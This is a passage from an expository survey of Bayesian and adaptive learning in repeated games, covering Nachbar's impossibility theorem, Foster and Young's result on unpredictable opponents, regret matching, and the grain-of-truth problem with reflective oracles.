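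To prove the theorem, suppose the sets are learnable and diverse, and let s be any pure strategy that the mismatcher considers possible for the matcher. By diversity, the matcher considers the evil twin of s possible for the mismatcher. By learnability, he would learn to predict it, so s cannot be optimal for him. Since s was arbitrary, the set of strategies that the mismatcher considers possible for him contains no pure best response.

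In other games, the twin takes the action that gives the player the least against whatever he does. Once the player can predict this, he expects at most about M a round from s, but he could get at least m from a best response. A patient player can accept low payoffs when he fears that any change would bring worse, and he may be wrong about that, since he never tests it. But no belief about his opponent can make him expect less than m from a best response, so if M is below m, fear cannot justify staying with s.

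### Randomising and settling for nearly the best

Randomising strategies do not escape the argument. Tossing a coin protects the matcher from any twin, but that does not guarantee that it is a best response. By Savage's point about mixed acts, a randomising strategy can be a best response only if all the actions it uses with positive probability are equally good. Its pure companion, which has an evil twin, would then be a best response too.

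A player who is content to come within ε of the best has more room, because he can take a bad action as long as he does so rarely. His 1997 paper had left mostly open whether players who both randomise and settle for near-optimal play could avoid the conflict. If they could, a little bounded rationality would solve the problem. Nachbar closed the gap with the number ξ. If a player takes an action with a probability above ξ, the action cannot cost him more than ε/ξ, or his whole strategy would lose more than ε. The companion takes only such actions, so its total loss, added up over all future rounds, is at most

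ε / ((1 − δ)ξ)

In matching pennies the companion can always show the side that the randomising strategy favours, so ξ can be close to one half. With a discount factor of 0.9, the companion loses at most about 20ε. But once the matcher can predict the evil twin, the companion loses almost 10. So ε must be at least about 0.5, or 0.05 a round, and no strategy in the set is closer to optimal than that. The minimum ε depends on ξ and the player's patience, but it is always above zero.

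### A forecaster more complicated than anything he expects

Nachbar describes the theorem as a game-theoretic relative of a point Dawid made in a 1985 comment on Oakes's article. A Bayesian has a set of processes that he thinks might be generating the data. If that set is cautious in roughly Nachbar's sense, his forecasts follow a rule more complicated than any process in the set. For example, someone who thinks the data are tosses of a coin of unknown bias considers only processes that ignore the past, yet his forecast after h heads in n tosses, (h + 1)/(n + 2), depends on the past. Similarly, someone who thinks his opponent remembers at most k rounds has to remember more than k rounds himself to work out which strategy she is using.

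In a game, players choose actions based on their forecasts, so a best response is usually as complicated as the forecasts behind it. Adding more complicated strategies to the set that players consider possible makes the best response more complicated too. The set includes the best response only when it contains so many strategies that nobody can learn to predict them all.

Suppose one of the people on the narrow path follows a pure strategy, a rule that picks north or south from the full record of past days, and thinks the other may be following the same rule. If both followed it, they would choose the same side every day and block each other for ever. The rule is its own evil twin, so if he could learn to predict an opponent who used it, it would not be his best response. Nachbar considers the principle that a rational player should regard whatever is optimal for him as possible for his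 opponent. If "regard as possible" means being able to learn to predict it, then in games like this no beliefs satisfy the principle. Each player must in effect be certain that the other is less sophisticated than he is, or at least different.

### How often would beliefs happen to include the truth?

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires only absolute continuity, the condition that players give positive probability to every event that can actually occur. Their beliefs need not cover a broad set of strategies. A defender of the theorem could say that sensible people's beliefs will usually meet this condition, whether or not they consider evil twins possible.

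Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, argue that absolute continuity is a much stronger condition than it looks. They use bets to prove the theorem on merging opinions. Suppose Peter is sure that a coin is fair, and Paula is sure that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. On each toss Peter pays her 9 if it lands heads, and she pays him 11 if it lands tails. Peter expects to gain 11/2 − 9/2 = 1 a toss, and Paula expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = 1. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of winning an average of 1 a toss in the long run and considers it impossible that the other will, so they disagree about which events have probability zero.

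Miller and Sanchirico show that the same thing happens whenever two people's forecasts keep differing by some fixed amount. A series of such bets turns the lasting disagreement into a conflict about what is possible. Assuming absolute continuity therefore already rules out lasting disagreement, and they conclude that most of the theorem's result comes from this assumption rather than from learning.

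Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, ask how likely two people are to meet the condition if their priors are drawn at random. A prior over infinite sequences of zeros and ones is determined by the probability it gives, after each finite history, that the next entry is a one. Suppose an independent coin toss sets this probability to 1/3 or 2/3 for each person and each history. After any history there is an even chance that the two people's forecasts differ by 1/3, so they will differ infinitely often. Miller and Sanchirico prove that, for a wide range of ways to draw priors at random, the probability that two people's forecasts ever merge is zero, even for just the next entry. Almost surely, there is an event that one person is certain of and the other gives probability zero.

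This result depends on what "at random" means. With the randomly drawn priors in the example, what a person expects after one history is unrelated to what he expects after a similar one. Real people see patterns, and often the same patterns, so their priors may have much more in common. Miller and Sanchirico would accept that. Their complaint is that Bayes' rule does not supply this common structure, and they want theorists to draw it from evidence about how people think. One could assume that both players choose from the same countable list of strategies, but then one has to explain why they agree on the list, and Nachbar's theorem does not guarantee that their best responses are on it. Sandroni (2000) defends absolute continuity differently, by showing that it does not exclude any observable behaviour that approaches Nash equilibrium. It can therefore describe every case in which learning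 succeeds, but we cannot infer from it how common those cases are.

### Learning only what optimal players would do

The evil twin in matching pennies has a good reason to behave as she does, because she wins every round. On the narrow path, however, the twin blocks herself as well by taking whichever side the other person takes, and no one trying to get past would do this forever.

Nachbar accepted that his diversity condition ignores payoffs and that a prudent player might consider them. Norman keeps the diversity condition and weakens learnability instead. Learnability covers every pair of strategies in the two sets, including pairs that no optimising players would use. For convergence to equilibrium, the players need to predict only the play that results when each chooses a near-best response to his beliefs. Norman calls this requirement *optimizing learnability*. He proves that if the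 sets contain near-best responses and the players learn to predict the play those responses generate, that play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium.

An evil twin is no longer enough to cause a conflict. The opponent must be what Norman calls an evil genius, who defeats the player's strategy while playing a near-best response herself. To identify the games in which such opponents exist, Norman replaces M with the most that a player can be sure of from a definite action when his opponent best-responds to it:

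M₁* = max over a₁ of [min over a₂ in BR₂(a₁) of u₁(a₁, a₂)]

where BR₂(a₁) is the set of player 2's best responses to a₁. If the matcher shows heads, the mismatcher's best response is tails, so M* is −1. This is below his minmax payoff of 0. If one person on the path goes north, the other's best response is to go south, and both earn 1. So M* is 1, above the minmax payoff of 1/2.

Norman proves that if M* is below m for both players and they are impatient enough, no diverse sets that contain near-best responses satisfy even the weaker form of learnability. The result covers matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, but not coordination games.

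He also gives an example in which learning succeeds. Two players repeat a coordination game, and each believes that the other's strategy remembers at most the last κ rounds, with a uniform prior over all such strategies. The narrow path is such a game if each person can keep to his own left or his own right, since they pass each other when both keep to the same hand. Suppose both choose at random until they pass, and then repeat what worked. If the choices are fifty-fifty, the probability that they are still blocking each other after ten days is 1 in 1,024. Each successful day makes both more confident that the other will do the same again, and repeating the choice soon becomes a near-best response. Norman proves that if κ is large enough, some strategies with this much memory are near-best responses that lead the players to coordinate in this way, and that both learn to predict the resulting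 play.

The set still contains strategies under which the two players block each other forever, and the players' responses to those strategies would not be close to optimal. This causes inconsistency under Nachbar's definition but not under Norman's, because the players' own strategies give histories of endless blocking probability zero.

Besides caution, the example needs two assumptions. The players must know an upper limit on each other's memory, because otherwise a strategy that has matched the record so far could still do something new at any later time. They must also accept nearly optimal play, which lets them randomise until they pass. Together these are far weaker than assuming that each player already knows which side the other will take.

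### Where the conflict remains

Norman's reply does not help when every near-optimal pair of strategies in the sets keeps randomising over every action. All histories can then occur, so learning to predict optimal play means learning to predict nearly everything. Nachbar's original argument therefore applies at every level of patience, as long as M is below m. So in matching pennies, where the only equilibrium is for both players to flip a fair coin in every round, a broad prior cannot guarantee that optimal players learn to predict each other.

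Players may still learn to predict each other without consistency. *Belief Learning* stresses that the theorem concerns which Bayesian models a theorist can construct, and that consistency is not necessary for convergence. In stochastic fictitious play, players count each other's moves but randomise a little when they choose their own. Norman notes that this process approaches an approximate equilibrium in repeated matching pennies. Each player believes throughout that the other plays with fixed probabilities, which is false while both are adjusting but nearly true once they have settled down. They learn to predict each other even though each began by treating the other's actual strategy as impossible.

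## Can players predict opponents whose payoffs they do not know?

A narrow belief can still be correct. Two people who play matching pennies for a dollar can each believe that the other tosses a fair coin in every round, and if both do so, their forecasts will always be right. They can work out this belief from the payoffs, but not if neither knows what winning and losing are worth to the other. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), prove that in such a game at least one player never learns to predict the other. Their result covers every possible belief, whereas Nachbar's theorem applies only to diverse sets of beliefs.

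### Pennies for ice cream

In their example, the players stake snacks instead of money. If both pennies show heads, the mismatcher buys the matcher an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, she buys him a milk shake. If he shows heads and she shows tails, he buys her a coke. If he shows tails and she shows heads, he buys her a bag of chips. They play once a day. Before the first day, nature draws each player's utility for each outcome from an interval, and neither player learns the other's utilities.

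Suppose first that both players care only about the current day. The mismatcher has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, ending with heads. The matcher confidently predicts tails next, so he will certainly show tails. But if the mismatcher also predicts well, she is nearly sure that he will show tails, so she shows heads and his forecast is wrong.

Both players can forecast accurately only if both randomise. If both are certain to show particular sides of the coin, one of them will lose, and an accurate forecast would have led that player to switch. If only one is certain, the other can predict that choice and has a definite best response, so she will not randomise either.

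A player who maximises expected utility randomises only when heads and tails give her exactly the same expected utility. Suppose the mismatcher's utility is 1.2 for the coke, 0.9 for the chips, −1 for buying the cone and −1.1 for buying the shake. If she believes he will show heads with probability p, her expected utility is 0.9 − 1.9p from heads and 2.3p − 1.1 from tails. These are equal only when p is 10/21, or about 0.476, so she shows heads for certain at p = 0.47 and tails for certain at p = 0.48.

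Her forecast depends on her initial beliefs and the record of play. There are 4ᵗ possible records after t days, so her possible forecasts form a countable list. With round utilities like these, a forecast could equal her point of indifference, 10/21, as it would under the uniform prior if he had shown heads on 9 of 19 days. But when nature draws her utilities from an interval, her point of indifference can lie anywhere in an interval, and the probability that it matches a forecast on the list is zero. So neither player ever randomises, and at least one of them forecasts badly every day.

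This argument requires that the list does not depend on her payoffs. Foster and Young assume that nature draws the two players' payoffs independently, so she learns nothing about what he will do from her own. If she could adjust her forecast to suit her payoffs, she could always set it to 10/21.

The game has an equilibrium in which he shows heads with probability 10/21, because that keeps her indifferent. But this probability depends on her payoffs, which he does not know, so he does not know his own equilibrium strategy.

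The matcher's forecasts may still be right on average across all the opponents he could be facing, as Ben's could be about Ada, but the actual mismatcher knows which side she will show. Foster and Young count this as a failure to predict. Their standard is demanding, since he may have used his evidence perfectly.

### The theorem

The theorem starts from a zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions, in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Matching pennies is the simplest case. Once, before play begins, Nature adds a random number to each player's payoff for each outcome, drawing each independently from a continuous distribution between −λ/2 and λ/2. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only his own payoffs.

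They then repeat the game for ever and see all past actions. They maximise exactly, with any discount factors below 1, and may use any forecasting rule based only on the actions they observe. A player learns to predict if

(1/T) × Σₜ |pₜ − qₜ|² → 0 as the number of rounds T grows

where pₜ is his forecast for round t, qₜ is the set of probabilities with which his opponent actually chooses, and the sum runs over the first T rounds. This allows bad forecasts as long as they become rare.

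If λ is small enough, two things are true with probability one, for almost all payoffs that nature could draw:

- At least one player never learns to predict the other.
- Play does not come close to Nash equilibrium. In each round, one can measure how far the players' probabilities are from the nearest ones used at any point in any equilibrium of the repeated game. The average squared distance does not shrink to zero.

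The condition on λ keeps the altered game similar to the original, so the theorem holds even when the players know each other's payoffs to within a millionth of a cent.

Foster and Young derive a corollary for any finite game with any number of players. If nature adds a normally distributed error to every payoff, there is a positive probability that some player never learns to predict and play stays away from equilibrium. Normal errors can be of any size, so they sometimes turn the game into one like matching pennies. But this probability can be very small. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the errors would have to make one player prefer cooperating with a cooperator and the other prefer cooperating with a defector. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability of this is less than one in 10⁵⁰. The corollary therefore gives little reason to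 expect such failures in most games, but the theorem gives a strong reason to expect them in games where players want to outguess each other.

### When players are patient

Jordan used the indifference argument in 1993, but only for players who care about nothing beyond the current round. Patient players are harder to analyse for two reasons. They can follow rules that respond to each other's past moves without ever randomising, and such rules might be predictable. They can also be indifferent between two plans for the whole future, which is a more complicated condition than the equation that gave 10/21.

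To deal with the first problem, Foster and Young show that accurate forecasts would force even patient players to randomise. Suppose both players learn to predict. Then, for any number m, there is some history after which both are very likely to forecast accurately for the next m rounds. Each can secure an average payoff of about zero by tossing a coin in every round, so each expects at least about that much. Because the game is nearly zero-sum and the players expect nearly the same course of play, their expected payoffs must nearly sum to zero, so each expects almost exactly zero.

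If the matcher were nearly certain to show heads in the next round, the mismatcher would foresee it. She could then show tails, win about 1, and toss a coin in every later round, which would be better than the zero she expects. But she is already playing optimally, so the matcher cannot be nearly certain to show heads. The same reasoning applies to tails and to the mismatcher's choice, so both players randomise. Every outcome of that round is then reasonably likely, so the argument can be repeated after any outcome, for all m rounds.

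The second problem is to show that this much randomising has probability zero. A player who randomises in all m rounds must be indifferent between showing heads m times in a row and showing tails m times in a row, assuming he plays optimally afterwards. Adding the same amount w to his payoffs for the two outcomes in which he shows heads raises the first plan's payoff by w in each of the m rounds. His later payoffs may also change, but with a discount factor of 0.9 and m equal to 50, the rounds after the first 50 carry only about half a per cent of the total weight. For large m, the first plan's advantage therefore increases steadily with w and is zero for at most one value of w. Nature draws that exact value with probability zero, and because there are only countably many histories at which this could matter, the probability that it happens at any of them is also zero.

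The theorem's second conclusion follows from the same argument. When λ is small, both players randomise in every round of every equilibrium of the repeated game, so players who stayed close to equilibrium would also have to randomise for m rounds in a row.

### Payoffs from a list

The proof requires payoffs that can lie anywhere in an interval. Young points out that the result can fail if the payoffs come from a finite or countable list. A player can then give every possible type of opponent a positive probability, as Ben did with Ada's costs, and so satisfy absolute continuity.

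A grain of truth limits the number of bad forecasts, and this limit connects the two cases. Suppose each of the mismatcher's four utilities is a three-digit number, with all 1,000 values equally likely, so there are 10¹² possible mismatchers. If the matcher knows how each of them would play, he gives her actual strategy a probability of 10⁻¹². The expected number of rounds in which his forecast is wrong by 0.1 or more is then at most ln(10¹²)/(2 × 0.1²), or about 1,400. Adding a digit to each utility raises this limit by about 460 rounds, so the limit grows without bound as digits are added. Learning becomes slower as payoffs are graded more finely, but it is impossible only when the grading is infinitely fine.

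This approach still requires the matcher to know how each type would play. Kalai and Lehrer obtained that knowledge by assuming that the players start in equilibrium. Young thinks the realistic assumption is that payoffs lie in an interval, because a player can at most hope to know the range of his opponent's payoffs. He considers it much less realistic to assume that players optimise exactly.

### Testing a hypothesis

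Foster and Young's *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003) keeps the ignorance about payoffs and relaxes the optimisation. Each player holds a hypothesis about the opponent, plays nearly a best response to it, tests it often against her recent actions, and replaces it when it fails. In Young's simplified version, each player follows these steps:

1. Choose at random a model p of the opponent, which gives the probability of each of her actions in every future round.
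2. Play a smoothed best response to p.
3. In each round, start a test with probability 1/s, where s is a large number.
4. Once a test starts, record how often the opponent takes each action over the next s rounds. If these frequencies differ from p by more than a tolerance τ, go back to step 1. Otherwise keep p and go back to step 2.

A smoothed best response favours better actions without choosing the best one every time. A common version gives each action a probability proportional to e^(U/σ), where U is the action's expected payoff and σ is a small number. In matching pennies for a dollar with σ = 0.1, a matcher who predicts that his opponent will show heads with probability 0.6 shows heads 98 per cent of the time. If he predicts heads with probability 0.51, he shows heads 60 per cent of the time and expects to lose less than two cents a round compared with always showing heads.

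Smoothing removes the need for exact indifference. In equilibrium, the matcher shows heads with probability 10/21 against a mismatcher with a taste for coke. A matcher who maximises exactly would do this only if he were indifferent. With smoothing, he does it when his model of the mismatcher puts the probability of heads at about 0.498, and models very close to that one lead to nearly the same behaviour.

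The players find such models by elimination. Suppose the matcher's model gives heads a probability of 0.6, so he nearly always shows heads. If the mismatcher's model does not fit this behaviour, she soon rejects it. If it does fit, she nearly always shows tails, and he soon rejects his own model. Only a pair of models close to equilibrium is likely to pass both players' tests for long. For any ε > 0, if s is large enough and τ small enough, the players are in an ε-equilibrium of the stage game in at least 1 − ε of all rounds. If they slowly increase s and reduce τ, their behaviour converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria. At any sufficiently late date they are therefore very likely to be close to equilibrium, but they may still leave it from time to time.

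The original version allows hypotheses about the opponent's whole repeated-game strategy. At least 1 − ε of the time, the players' strategies for the rest of the game form an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game. For long stretches they are also nearly subgame perfect, meaning they would be close to an equilibrium after any history, even one that never occurs.

The main drawback is that the search is slow, because a player whose model fails draws another without learning anything from how the first one failed. In matching pennies for a dollar with σ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05 on the probability of heads, only about one random pair of models in 10,000 would pass both tests. If each test takes 1,000 rounds, the players will typically need about ten million rounds to find such a pair, and games with more actions take much longer.

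*Learning with Hazy Beliefs* instead keeps players rational and good at predicting, but adds a small random component to their beliefs. A tiny shift in the matcher's forecast can change his choice from heads to tails, so he can appear to toss a coin even though he is never indifferent. Players again come arbitrarily close to equilibrium in any finite game.

### Which equilibrium the tests find

Many games have several equilibria, and the basic procedure gives no one any particular reason to leave a bad one. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, add a second way to abandon a model. A player whose model has passed its test may still draw a new one, with probability

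ξ^f(U)

where U is the payoff he expects, f is an increasing function with positive values, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. Satisfied players therefore explore less. Yang and Wu prove that as ξ approaches zero, the players spend almost all their time in the approximate equilibria where the least satisfied player, measured by f(U), is as satisfied as possible.

The first example is the stag hunt. Each hunter earns 4 if both hunt stag, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, and nothing for hunting stag alone. If f(U) = U and ξ = 0.01, a hunter explores with probability 10⁻⁸ per test at the stag equilibrium and 10⁻⁶ at the hare equilibrium. The hunters therefore abandon hare about 100 times as readily as stag, and eventually hunt stag nearly all the time.

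In the second example, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. Each gets 2 if they go together to their own favourite event, 1 if they go together to the other event, and nothing if they go separately. If both use f(U) = U, the two equilibria are equally stable, because the less happy person gets 1 in each. But if the football fan uses f(U) = U − 0.1, the lower value of f is 0.9 at the opera and 1 at the football, so they nearly always go to the football.

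The football fan gains by being harder to satisfy, much as patient players in other models gain by teaching their opponents. The opera fan could reverse the outcome by using U − 0.2, and each player would then have a reason to choose an even lower function. Yang and Wu take the functions as given, so their result predicts which equilibrium emerges only if something else determines how hard each player is to satisfy.

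### Rules that ignore the other player's payoffs

Hypothesis testing does not use the opponent's payoffs, so it is an uncoupled rule, like those in Schipper's examples of strategic teaching. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, show that uncoupled rules are limited even if nobody has to optimise. They consider players who adjust their probabilities smoothly and without randomness, based only on everyone's current probabilities and their own payoffs. No such rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with only one equilibrium.

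The proof uses a three-player game of Jordan's. Each player shows heads or tails. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. In the only equilibrium, everyone shows heads with probability 1/2. The first player's probability must keep the third player indifferent between heads and tails, so a slight change in the third player's payoffs can move it to, say, 0.51, while the other players' probabilities stay at 1/2.

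At this new equilibrium the first player must stop adjusting. But his rule cannot depend on the third player's payoffs, so he must also stop at 0.51 in the original game, where the equilibrium is at 1/2. His rule therefore does not move him back towards 1/2 when the others are already there. The same is true of the other two players, so the original equilibrium cannot be stable.

Hypothesis testing avoids this result because it uses random search and the record of the last s rounds. Young describes a simplified form of regret testing that does not require a model of the opponent. A player draws a set of probabilities for his actions at random and uses it for s rounds. He then calculates how much more he would have earned by playing each single action throughout, and draws again if the largest gain exceeds a tolerance. Suppose the matcher tosses a fair coin for 1,000 rounds while the mismatcher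 shows heads in 700 of them. The matcher breaks even on average, but would have earned 0.4 a round by always showing heads, so he draws again. The version in *Regret Testing* does not require players to observe their opponent's actions, yet they still come arbitrarily close to equilibrium in any finite two-person game.

*Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) examines how much memory such a search requires. It first considers equilibria in definite actions, and shows that remembering one round is not enough. The example is a game that amounts to matching pennies with an extra option, "stop". If both players stop, each wins 1, and if only one stops, the other wins 1. The only equilibrium in definite actions is for both to stop.

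In every other outcome, one player wins 1 and the other gets nothing. The winner must repeat his action because he does not know his opponent's payoffs, which might make this outcome the only equilibrium. Only the loser can change, so the players can never reach the outcome where both stop, because the winner would have to stop too.

If players remember the last two rounds, a simple rule works in every game that has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. If nobody changed his action between the last two rounds, and a player's own action is a best response to the others', he repeats it. Otherwise he chooses at random. The players eventually reach an equilibrium by chance, repeat it once by chance, and then stay there.

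If players don't know each other's payoffs, remembering a fixed number of rounds is not enough for them to learn mixed equilibria. Suppose the matcher remembers ten rounds, and both players showed heads in all ten. In ordinary matching pennies, this happens in equilibrium about once in every million sequences of ten rounds, and he should keep choosing heads about half the time. But if his opponent likes showing heads, he should nearly always show heads too. His record and his own payoffs are the same in both cases, so he must play the same way in both, which is wrong in at least one of them.

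Hart and Mas-Colell solve this by changing how players use their limited memory. Once the players find frequencies that pass everybody's test, each stops updating the record and plays those frequencies forever. Their probabilities are then close to equilibrium in every later round, but they can no longer respond if an opponent changes. Hart and Mas-Colell regard exhaustive experimentation as key to these results. Merely forbidding players to choose their currently worst action would prevent convergence in Jordan's game.

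### Regret matching

Players can reach a weaker kind of equilibrium without an exhaustive search. The procedure in Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), is called regret matching. Suppose a player chose action j in the last round. For every other action k, he calculates how much more he would have earned if he had played k every time he played j, averaged over all t rounds so far:

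D(j, k) = (1/t) × Σ [u(k, others' actions) − u(j, others' actions)]

where the sum runs over the rounds in which he played j, and u is his payoff. If D(j, k) is positive, it is his regret, and he switches to k with probability D(j, k)/μ, where μ is a large constant. Otherwise he does not switch to k. With the remaining probability he plays j again.

Suppose a driver in the game of chicken has swerved in 12 of 20 rounds. The other driver swerved in 9 of those 12 and drove on in 3, so the first driver earned 9 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 60 in them. If he had driven on instead, he would have earned 9 × 7 = 63. The difference of 3, averaged over all 20 rounds, gives a regret of 0.15. If he swerved in the last round and μ is 15, he switches to driving on with probability 0.15/15 = 0.01.

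If every player follows this procedure, then with probability one the frequencies with which they play each combination of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. A regret measures how much a player would have gained in past play by following a rule like Aumann's "whenever I would swerve, drive on instead", so when all the regrets vanish, the frequencies satisfy the definition of a correlated equilibrium. The players need no mediator because they coordinate through their shared history.

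The theorem does not determine where in this set the frequencies will end up, and they may keep moving. It also covers only averages over the whole record, so a player's choice in any particular round can remain hard to predict, and players using this procedure do not try to predict it.

In what Young calls unconditional regret matching, a player considers only the regret for not having played some fixed action in every past round. This leads to a still larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria, in which nobody would gain by committing to a single action before hearing the mediator's suggestion. *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, gives a variant of regret matching for players who know only their available actions and the payoffs they have received. Every limit point of the frequencies of their play is still a correlated equilibrium.

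### Learning the game instead of the opponent

In zero-sum games, a player can do well without predicting the opponent, because an equilibrium strategy secures the value of the game against anyone. If he doesn't know the game, he can learn about the game instead of the opponent. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an algorithm that does this in Markov games, where the players' actions determine their rewards and, with some randomness, their next position. The players meet in a series of episodes of equal length. At first they do not know the rewards or the probabilities of moving between positions.

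The method is posterior sampling. The algorithm starts with a prior over possible games and updates it by Bayes' rule on the moves and rewards it observes. Before each episode it draws one game at random from the posterior, computes an equilibrium strategy for that game, and plays it for the whole episode. Its regret is the total, over all episodes, of the equilibrium value of the true game minus the reward it actually expects from the strategies in use. With S positions, A actions for one player and B for the other, H steps per episode and K episodes, the expected regret is at most

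37 × H × S × √(A × B × K × H × log(S × A × B × K × H))

The limit on total regret holds whatever the opponent does, on average over games drawn from the prior. It grows roughly with the square root of K, the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode approaches zero as K increases.

The proof relies on the sampled game and the true game having the same probability distribution given the record so far, which makes their expected values equal. In the sampled game, an opponent who departs from her equilibrium strategy cannot lower the algorithm's payoff. The algorithm's expected regret is therefore at most the difference between what the two players' actual strategies would earn it in the sampled game and in the true one, and this difference shrinks as the record grows. An opponent can influence which positions the algorithm sees, but she cannot change what a given move does there,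 so the game stays the same even as she learns.

Yueh and colleagues tested the algorithm in a chase on a 3 × 3 grid whose edges wrap around. One player tries to stay away from the other for ten steps, and each moves in the intended direction only 75 per cent of the time. Over 50 runs, the fleeing player's regret was highest against an opponent who knew the true game and lowest against one who used a form of fictitious play. When both used posterior sampling, it stayed close to zero. The theoretical limit on regret is much looser. With 81 positions and four actions per player, it exceeds the most a player could lose until about 12 billion episodes have been played.

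This success depends on information that Foster and Young's players lack. In a zero-sum game, a player who learns his own payoffs also learns his opponent's, since hers are the negative of his. The algorithm is also designed to reach only the equilibrium value. Against a mismatcher who always shows heads, a matcher who knows the game and plays his equilibrium strategy breaks even on average, while one who predicts her wins every round. Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player the equilibrium payoff. Two people who meet on a narrow path can block each other every day if each follows a different equilibrium. Yueh and colleagues leave such games for future work.

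## Can a prior contain the agents who use it?

Players who use regret matching or posterior sampling do not try to predict their opponents, but a Bayesian who does needs a prior that gives his opponent's actual strategy some weight. If she is a Bayesian too, her strategy is a best response to her own prior, which must also give his strategy some weight. The grain of truth problem, which Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) address in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, is to find a class of strategies that is large enough to be interesting and also contains the best responses of players whose priors range over it.

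Some small classes of strategies contain a best response to every prior over the class. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until the opponent defects, including those that also start defecting unprovoked after a set number of rounds. The class loses this property if tit-for-tat is added. A player might defect because he expects his opponent to defect, and then see her cooperate. He may now do best to cooperate through her retaliation, hoping that she is playing tit-for-tat and will return to cooperation, but no strategy in the class does that.

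Adding the missing best response does not help for long. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes, including his new strategy in her prior changes her best response, and including hers in his prior then changes his again. The class of all strategies avoids this loop, but it is too large for any prior to give every member a positive probability.

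### Why computable strategies are not enough

The class of computable strategies, those a Turing machine can carry out, is a natural candidate between these extremes. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory and time. The class includes any rule that a person could write as a program, and because there are only countably many programs, a prior can give every computable strategy a positive probability.

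Nachbar pointed out in 1997 that his theorem applies to this class. The class is diverse because a program that runs another program and relabels its output is still a program. So in matching pennies, a player whose prior gives weight to every computable strategy has no computable best response. If he had one, its evil twin would also be computable, since the mismatcher could run the same program and show the opposite side. The same holds for programs that toss coins, because another program can compute roughly which side such a program favours and always show the other side.

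The player cannot even compute his forecast. He would need a list of the programs that always produce an answer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it finishes. He can instead list all programs and run each for longer and longer, which gives estimates of their probabilities that only rise towards the true values. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, uses a mixture of this kind. Although the mixture belongs to its own class, AIXI's choices do not, because AIXI must know which of two actions has the higher value, and it cannot tell from such estimates how far they are below the true values. Two AIXI agents therefore fall outside each other's priors.

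### A device that answers questions about its own users

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives a program answers it could not compute. The best-known oracle determines whether an ordinary program will ever finish. A player with this oracle could best-respond to ordinary programs, but his own strategy would be a program that uses the oracle, and the oracle does not cover such programs. He would need a stronger oracle to handle opponents like himself, and the same problem would recur at every level.

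In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano removed the need for levels with the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question asks whether a given program outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or pick one at random.

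This last rule prevents contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A program can ask about itself because, by a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, it can obtain its own code. Let q be the chance that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were less than 1/2, the program would output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and q would be 1. If q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and q would be 0. Only q = 1/2 is consistent. Matching pennies works the same way, since if one player forecasts that the other will play heads with any probability other than 1/2, the other has a reason to depart from the forecast.

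The oracle has similar freedom with programs that may never finish. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs for ever, the oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5. Any answer is allowed for p in between, which amounts to dividing the missing 0.2 between the two outputs.

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit computable. This means an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell at any stage how close the guesses are. Their program numbers all the questions and builds tables that answer the first k of them with probabilities in steps of 1/2ᵏ. It checks each table for contradictions by running the programs the questions ask about for k steps. If a table passes, it extends the table to question k + 1, and if no extension passes, it goes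 back and tries another table. Each level has finitely many tables, so the program backs up to any level only finitely often, and every answer eventually settles.

### Closing the class

Now let the class contain every strategy that a program can carry out with access to one particular reflective oracle, which includes all the computable strategies. A Bayesian whose prior ranges over this class can find any program's probability of showing heads by asking the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions locate it to within a thousandth. He can then forecast by averaging these probabilities over the programs, using his posterior weights. Because he can compute this forecast with the oracle's help, it is itself a rule in the class.

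His best response is in the class too. Suppose he has estimated V(heads) and V(tails), the expected payoffs of the two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If they are exactly equal, no amount of further calculation will establish it, because the next decimal place might always differ. So he writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If heads is better, the answer is yes, and if tails is better, it is no. If they are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are optimal.

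The oracle's random answers also explain how such players can reach an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A Bayesian has no positive reason to randomize, but when two actions tie, the oracle's answer determines which one he takes, and the probabilities of its answers have to be consistent with what everyone else expects.

### A prior that forbids trying

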